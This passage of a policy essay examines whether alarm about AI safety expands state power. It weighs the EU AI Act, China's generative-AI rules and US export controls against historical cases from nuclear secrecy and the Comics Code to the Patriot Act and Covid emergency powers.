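The European Union is a better example of safety language leading to real power. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before the alarm about extinction. *How the State Built This AI Moment*, published in The New Atlantis in 2023, argued that the draft was meant to encourage people to use AI by giving them confidence in it. After ChatGPT was released, legislators added duties for companies that make general-purpose models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from these companies, test their models, and make them restrict or withdraw a model.

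Fines for those companies can reach 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For banned practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, the figures are 7 per cent or €35 million. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million for breaking the rules on general-purpose models and up to $1.4 billion for a banned practice.

The Act gives governments much more freedom than companies. Its largest gap is that it does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever uses it. It bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, except to look for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in serious crimes, normally with permission from a judge or an independent authority. Each country also decides how far its own public bodies can be fined.

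The Act does protect people from some official abuses. It bans social scoring and restricts facial recognition, which a government that wanted only to expand its power would hardly have done. Europe fits the charge of drift better than the charge of invention or exploitation. Legislators extended a law about ordinary products to frontier models because they were worried, and the Commission gained new powers over companies.

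### China's definition of safety

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and China's rules for generative AI use it in both senses. Under measures in force since August 2023, a service open to the public must uphold "core socialist values". It must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms national unity, and the same article forbids discrimination and false information. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt research that companies do not offer to the public.

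A 2024 technical standard sets out how companies prove their models safe. The developer keeps at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, many of them political, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The developer also keeps at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. The second rule stops a developer from passing with a model that avoids politics altogether. Other parts of the standard cover privacy, bias and commercial secrets, as a safety standard in any country might.

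This is the clearest case of officials using safety rules to control opinion. But fear of superintelligence had little to do with it, because the Communist Party had controlled newspapers, websites and social media in similar ways for years. China's government also worries about losing control of AI, and Hot Air reports that the government's official safety framework warns of AI that accelerates its own improvement. Yet when Amodei called for a slower pace, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, criticized "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Beijing would have had little reason to discourage alarm if it were mainly useful for enlarging states.

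The example still matters for the law Amodei wants, because once a regulator can decide whether a model is safe enough to release, a later government can add to the definition of safety. Proposals that list particular dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, make this harder than a general duty to be safe would.

### Safety or rivalry

In the United States, officials have gained more power from arguments about rivalry and national security than from warnings about extinction. They have restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. They used security powers against Anthropic in February, and in June the Commerce Department made the company cut off foreign users' access to two models. The federal measures that came out of the safety debate in 2026 were voluntary.

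Rivalry does not always lead to more control. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Trump has argued for milder rules on the grounds that China might catch up. Rivalry tends to increase the state's power over trade, suppliers and military contracts while reducing its interest in how companies build their models. It also increases public spending. The New Atlantis points out that governments had been funding AI and writing national strategies for it since at least 2017, in the hope of economic growth and military strength, long before most politicians mentioned extinction.

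Amodei uses both arguments. He says Congress should slow frontier AI development for safety, block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and stop Chinese companies from using data centres remotely. He connects these measures by arguing that a larger American lead would give companies more time to be careful. When he made a similar case in June, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* used a phrase that the *Global Times* also used three months later.

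Congress might pass the export controls even if it disliked all five of his principles, because the administration already accepts the reasoning behind the controls. The safety campaign would then have helped expand the government's power over trade without slowing any American laboratory.

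## What earlier alarms and emergencies show

The charge of drift depends on the historical claim that governments keep the powers they take while people are frightened. Critics of AI safety usually cite the Patriot Act or Covid as evidence. The American economic historian Robert Higgs gave the fullest theory behind the claim in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He described a ratchet effect, in which government grows during a crisis and does not shrink back to its former size afterwards.

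### Higgs's ratchet

Higgs divides each episode into five stages. Government grows at its normal pace, expands suddenly when the crisis begins, stays large while the crisis lasts, shrinks when it ends, and then resumes normal growth from a higher starting point.

Under the ratchet theory, a crisis leaves a government bigger than it would otherwise have been. Being bigger than before the crisis is not enough to prove this, because the government would have grown anyway. Suppose a budget of 100 grows by 3 per cent a year and would reach 134 after ten peaceful years. If a war doubles the budget and it falls back to 130 by the tenth year, there is no ratchet. If it falls only to 150, the ratchet accounts for 16 of the extra 50.

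Higgs cares more about what a government is allowed to do than about what it spends. A government at war could raise taxes and pay soldiers enough that they volunteer. It usually drafts them at low pay instead. Higgs thinks this is partly because voters can add up their taxes but not what a conscript has lost. Officials can do this because frightened people want immediate action and know too little to judge the alternatives.

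He attributes the incomplete retreat mainly to a change in people's beliefs. Citizens who have lived through wartime controls notice that elections still took place and churches stayed open, so the old warnings about government control seem exaggerated. Some have also built careers in the new agencies. As a result, fewer people object to government control when the next crisis comes.

Higgs gives some of his evidence in *How War Amplified Federal Power in the Twentieth Century* (1999), an article for FEE, a free-market foundation. Federal spending was less than 2 per cent of national output in 1914, 10 per cent in 1939 and 15 per cent in 1949. During the First World War the government took over the railways and telephones and set up more than 5,000 agencies. By the end of 1920 it had scrapped most of this apparatus, but it kept two laws passed in 1917.

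The Trading with the Enemy Act let the president control dealings in gold and foreign exchange. Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the banks in March 1933, when the country was at peace. In 1977 Congress moved the act's peacetime emergency powers into a new statute, which Trump later used to impose the tariffs that the Supreme Court ended. Officials used the Espionage Act in the Second World War to bar scores of newspapers from the mail, and prosecutors still use it against people who leak secrets.

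### Does the ratchet show up in the figures?

Economists have mostly tested the theory on spending, with mixed results. In *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, Holcombe (1993) examined American federal spending since 1800 and found apparent ratchets after the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. After allowing for war-related spending and for the tendency of each year's budget to resemble the last, he could clearly identify only the ratchets from the First World War and the Depression.

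Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, studied government spending in Britain and Sweden from the early nineteenth century. They found some evidence of a ratchet in Britain, particularly after 1948, but it came from rapid spending in good times. They concluded that ratchets are not a general cause of government growth. Their figures also suggest this. Britain fought in both world wars and Sweden in neither, yet in 2006 the Swedish government spent 54.3 per cent of national output and the British government 43.5 per cent.

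Two other studies give Higgs more support. *Cyclical ratcheting in government spending* (Hercowitz and Strawczynski, 2004) found that in rich countries between 1975 and 1998, the government's share of output rose in recessions and only partly fell in recoveries. A working-paper version estimated a small long-run effect, about 2 per cent of output. *Post-WWII Redistribution in the US* (Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano, 2024) confirmed an earlier finding that when America cut its defence budget after the war, payments to households rose by more than they had fallen when defence spending went up. The effect was strongest in economic booms. Much of the immediate rise went to veterans, and few people would consider their benefits a threat to liberty.

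Higgs replies to such tests in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, arguing that spending figures miss the scope and power of government. He is right that the Espionage Act costs almost nothing to keep. But a theory is harder to refute when it relies on evidence outside the statistics, and a historian who looks for surviving powers will find more of those than of powers that disappeared.

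Studies of emergency declarations bear more directly on liberty. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the ordinary risk were 4 per cent a year, the risk during an emergency would be 7 per cent, so most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage. Some leaders who already intend to weaken democracy also declare emergencies to help them do it, so the declaration is not always the underlying cause of the erosion.

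Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that the easier it is to declare an emergency, the more human rights suffer. To their surprise, countries whose constitutions give the executive more advantages in an emergency also had more deaths in natural disasters of the same severity. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. This is evidence against the assumption that people must give up liberty to get safety, though countries with such constitutions may differ in other ways.

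Averages like these reveal little about how a power persists or ends. The eight cases below range from the atomic bomb to comic books and a software fault. Each covers whether the danger was real, who raised the alarm, what power followed, whether the power outlasted the danger, and whether anyone used it for other purposes.

### Keeping bombs and codes secret

The scientists who built the atomic bomb were among the first to warn the public about it, and many lobbied for civilian control. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It gave a civilian commission a monopoly on the material for bombs and made almost all knowledge about nuclear weapons and nuclear power secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it. The maximum penalty for passing on such knowledge with intent to harm the United States was death.

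Secrecy did less to stop the spread of nuclear weapons than its supporters hoped. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, helped by information that spies had passed on during the war, before the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 existed. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to secrets to design a bomb from published work, and by 1967 they had produced a credible design. Control of plutonium and enriched uranium has probably done much more to limit the number of nuclear powers than secrecy has.

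The commission also used secrecy to protect itself. In an April 1947 memo, it told staff not to release documents about radiation experiments on people if the documents might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but the secrecy rule is still law. In 1979 the government used it to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case six months later, after similar material appeared elsewhere.

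Encryption is an earlier case of a government restricting software it considered dangerous. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, so nobody could export it without a licence. Intelligence agencies and the FBI feared that they would no longer be able to listen in on foreign governments and criminals. Their fear was partly justified, but ordinary people also needed encryption to protect their messages and bank details.

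In the early 1990s, US companies could generally export encryption programs only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and in 1995 a French student found one in about eight days using idle computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken 2⁸⁸ times as long. In 1996 the Clinton administration used the export rule, which was aimed at foreigners, to seek access for the police at home. It let companies sell 56-bit products abroad if they promised to develop systems with spare keys that the authorities could obtain.

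The controls failed because people could copy the code. Philip Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread across the internet in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for three years before giving up. Volunteers later carried PGP abroad legally as printed books and scanned the pages. Under pressure from companies and lawsuits, the government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000. But the weak keys remained in old software, and the abandoned rule was still endangering people in 2015, when researchers discovered that attackers could make many browsers and websites fall back on those keys.

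### Publishers and biologists make their own rules

In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told American parents that comic books were turning their children into delinquents. A Senate subcommittee held televised hearings that April, and by October the publishers had adopted the Comics Code. It banned vampires, forbade the words "horror" and "terror" in titles, and required that stories never create disrespect for the police. The number of titles fell from about 650 to 250 in two years.

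No law made publishers obey, but wholesalers refused to carry comics without the code's seal. The rules ruined the horror line of EC Comics, a successful rival of the firms that ran the association. In 1956 the code's administrator objected to an EC story because its hero, an astronaut, was black. The code lasted until 2011, when the last publishers left it. The following year the library scholar Carol Tilley used Wertham's own papers to show that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence.

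Wertham comes closest in these cases to inventing a fear, though he seems to have believed in the danger. He wanted a law against selling crime comics to young children, and he thought the industry's code, which he hadn't asked for, was inadequate. Canada criminalised crime comics in 1949 and repealed the ban only in 2018, so the same alarm led to a criminal law there and an industry code in the United States.

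Biologists restrained themselves before any public panic. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another, because the resulting organisms might spread disease. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach for the laboratories it funded.

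Government scientists then tested the fear by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The mice were far less likely to become infected this way than by exposure to the virus itself. The institutes relaxed the rules from 1978 onwards. Congress considered more than a dozen bills and passed none. The feared epidemics have not happened, and no one seems to have used the guidelines for anything other than safety.

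The pause worked among people who mostly depended on the same funder and had little to sell. It did not extend to the Soviet Union, which was starting a large secret programme to develop biological weapons, including genetically engineered ones.

### The ozone layer and the year 2000

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers disputed this for years. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The treaty also required members to restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Later amendments banned them almost completely.

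Countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controls. UN scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066, so the danger the treaty addresses still exists. In 2016 members extended the treaty to gases that warm the climate but do not harm ozone. This gave it a new purpose, but they negotiated the change openly and each country could decide whether to ratify it.

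DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came to support international limits in 1986. It expected to sell substitutes at higher prices, which makes it a clear example of a "bootlegger", a group that supports regulation because it stands to profit, but the rules it backed protected everybody.

The year 2000 problem came from programs that stored years as two digits and might treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers and consultants raised the alarm, and the consultants profited from it. The US Commerce Department estimated that American companies and public bodies would spend about $100 billion on repairs. Congress gave the government little power over the repairs. A 1998 law protected companies that shared information about the fault in good faith, and relaxed antitrust rules until July 2001 to allow such sharing. A 1999 law limited lawsuits over failures that occurred before 2003.

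The Y2K bug caused few serious failures. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told that their babies had a low risk of Down's syndrome. People still argue over whether repairs made beforehand prevented a disaster, because countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also escaped one. Those countries may have benefited from programs that others had already fixed, and they could repair some faults after the problems appeared. The bug was real, but at least some of the money was probably wasted.

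### The Patriot Act and Covid

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. It widened the government's powers to search and eavesdrop. The Justice Department had wanted some of these powers for years, which is one of the signs that an emergency is being exploited. Congress set 16 sections to expire at the end of 2005, but in March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

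Two months later a secret court accepted that Section 215, which covered business records "relevant" to an investigation, allowed the government to collect the phone records of nearly all Americans. The public learned of this from Edward Snowden in June 2013. An official review board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and Section 215 lapsed in March 2020.

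Section 213 of the USA Patriot Act, which has no expiry date, lets agents search a property and tell the owner later. In the 2013 fiscal year, agents made 11,129 requests for such searches or for more time before telling the owner. Only 51 concerned terrorism, and most concerned drugs. The section had always covered ordinary crimes, so agents broke no rule, but supporters had presented the law to a frightened country as a defence against terrorists.

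Half the world's governments declared a state of emergency in 2020 in response to Covid, which had alarmed doctors and health agencies with good reason. In *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, Bate treats the pandemic as a reason to fear AI oversight, since powers claimed for safety "are rarely surrendered willingly". Britain's experience does not fit this well, because most of the temporary powers in its Coronavirus Act expired after two years, in March 2022. However, the lockdowns in England rested on a 1984 public-health law that is still in force.

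Hungary fits the claim about state power better. *Pandemic Backsliding*, from the Gothenburg research institute V-Dem, describes how on 30 March 2020 parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no time limit. Orbán gave up that power in June but declared another emergency in the autumn, and in May 2022 he changed the legal ground from the pandemic to the war in Ukraine.

The United States used an old health law to expel migrants at its borders about 2.8 million times between March 2020 and May 2023. By the end, most other pandemic restrictions had been lifted, and politicians openly defended the expulsions as border control.

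Democracies were no safer from unlawful emergencies during the pandemic. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) judged 115 of 853 emergency declarations unlawful, about 13 per cent, and found that autocracies were the more likely offenders. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found the reverse for the pandemic. A stronger rule of law was even associated with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour, perhaps because such countries set stricter conditions that a hurried government can break.

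### The results

| Case | Was the danger real? | Who raised the alarm? | What power followed? | Did it outlast the danger? | Did anyone turn it to other ends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear secrecy, 1946 | Yes | Scientists, then politicians worried about spies | State monopoly and automatic secrecy | The danger continues, but secrecy also covers ideas long in print | Yes, to hide experiments on people |
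| Comics, 1954 | No good evidence | A psychiatrist and senators | An industry code | Yes, until 2011 | Yes, to object to a black hero |
| Gene splicing, 1975 | Small, as far as is known | The researchers | A pause, then conditions on federal grants | The rules remain but are much looser | No known case |
| Ozone, 1987 | Yes | Chemists | Treaty limits on listed chemicals | The danger continues | Only by an open amendment |
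| Encryption, 1990s | Partly | Intelligence agencies and police | Export licences | Mostly withdrawn in 2000 | Yes, to seek access for police at home |
| Year 2000 | Yes, but its scale is disputed | Programmers and consultants | Limits on lawsuits, antitrust relief | No | No known case |
| Patriot Act, 2001 | Yes | The government, after an attack | Searches and surveillance | Some powers lapsed, most are permanent | Yes, mostly drug cases |
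| Covid, 2020 | Yes | Doctors and health agencies | Lockdowns, decrees, expulsions | Mostly no, but yes in Hungary | Yes, to control migration |

Five of the eight dangers were clearly real, and in three of those five cases someone used the emergency powers for other purposes. Critics of emergency powers therefore do not need to show that an alarm was false.

The three responses that nobody diverted were narrow. The ozone treaty lists the chemicals it covers, the year 2000 laws applied only until set dates, and the gene-splicing guidelines set precautions for particular experiments. Congress wrote the Patriot Act and the secrecy rule much more broadly, and officials could interpret them in secret. The comics code shows that private rules can also be broad and hard to challenge. Comics publishers escaped federal censorship, but writers still lost much of the freedom it would have taken.

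### How the choice of cases decides the answer

Of the 56 ways to choose three of these eight examples, ten include only powers that somebody used for other purposes, and one includes no such powers. A writer who wants to warn about the state can pick nuclear secrecy, the Patriot Act and Covid, while one who wants to reassure people can pick gene splicing, ozone and the Y2K bug. Both sets would be accurate. CSIS makes a similar choice when it compares AI with famine and overpopulation, as does anyone who compares AI only with the atomic bomb.

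The full set is also unrepresentative, because it contains only famous alarms that led to some kind of action, and most of the evidence is American. Dangers that caused too little alarm are missing. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last kind of asbestos until 1999. In 2013 the European Environment Agency published a review of 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment, which concluded that only four were false. The agency favours precaution, so it had reason to welcome that result, but the 88 cases included several dangers that critics had wrongly dismissed.

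The count also depends on judgements that the table doesn't show. Covid has one row, though Britain and Hungary could each have had their own, with opposite answers in one column. The answers also depend on when they are recorded, since the Patriot Act looked like a nearly perfect ratchet in 2006 and a less perfect one in 2020. Higgs would answer that a lapsed power can return in the next crisis, as the gold powers of 1917 did in 1933, and no present-day count can rule that out.

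### Which cases AI resembles

AI resembles different earlier cases depending on which part of it a government tries to control. Advanced chips and huge data centres are scarce and visible, like enriched uranium or CFC factories. Published models and research ideas are more like encryption software, because once people have copied them, a licence mostly restrains those who obey the law. Nuclear weapons are also easier to control through materials than through ideas, since the young physicists at Livermore could work out a design but could not have obtained the plutonium.

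The ozone treaty is an imperfect precedent for one on AI. Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, but a company that gives up a more capable model has no substitute to sell. Governments also knew which chemicals to ban, while the definition of a dangerous model keeps changing. The early nuclear age is a closer match, because the United States and China are competing over AI and some of its inventors have warned about their own work.

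The same is true of Asilomar, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily paused some work. But the biologists at Asilomar faced a danger they could test cheaply in mice, and they had not raised billions of dollars from investors. The year 2000 problem had a fixed date, and most of the argument about it was over within a few weeks of that date. Warnings about AI share no such date, so a year without a serious incident might reassure people without proving anything.

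The White House accord of September 2026 is an industry code. Lind observes that most successful examples of self-regulation come from industries that can do the public little harm, such as video games. The Comics Code at least bound its members, because wholesalers enforced it. Chipmakers and cloud companies could enforce an AI code by refusing to serve developers who broke the rules, though the history of EC Comics is a reason to check which competitors wrote them.

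The Patriot Act is the closer comparison if dangerous models can run on ordinary computers, which is the case that worried Howard. A sudden AI disaster of the kind Frazier wants legislators to prepare for would be more like Covid.
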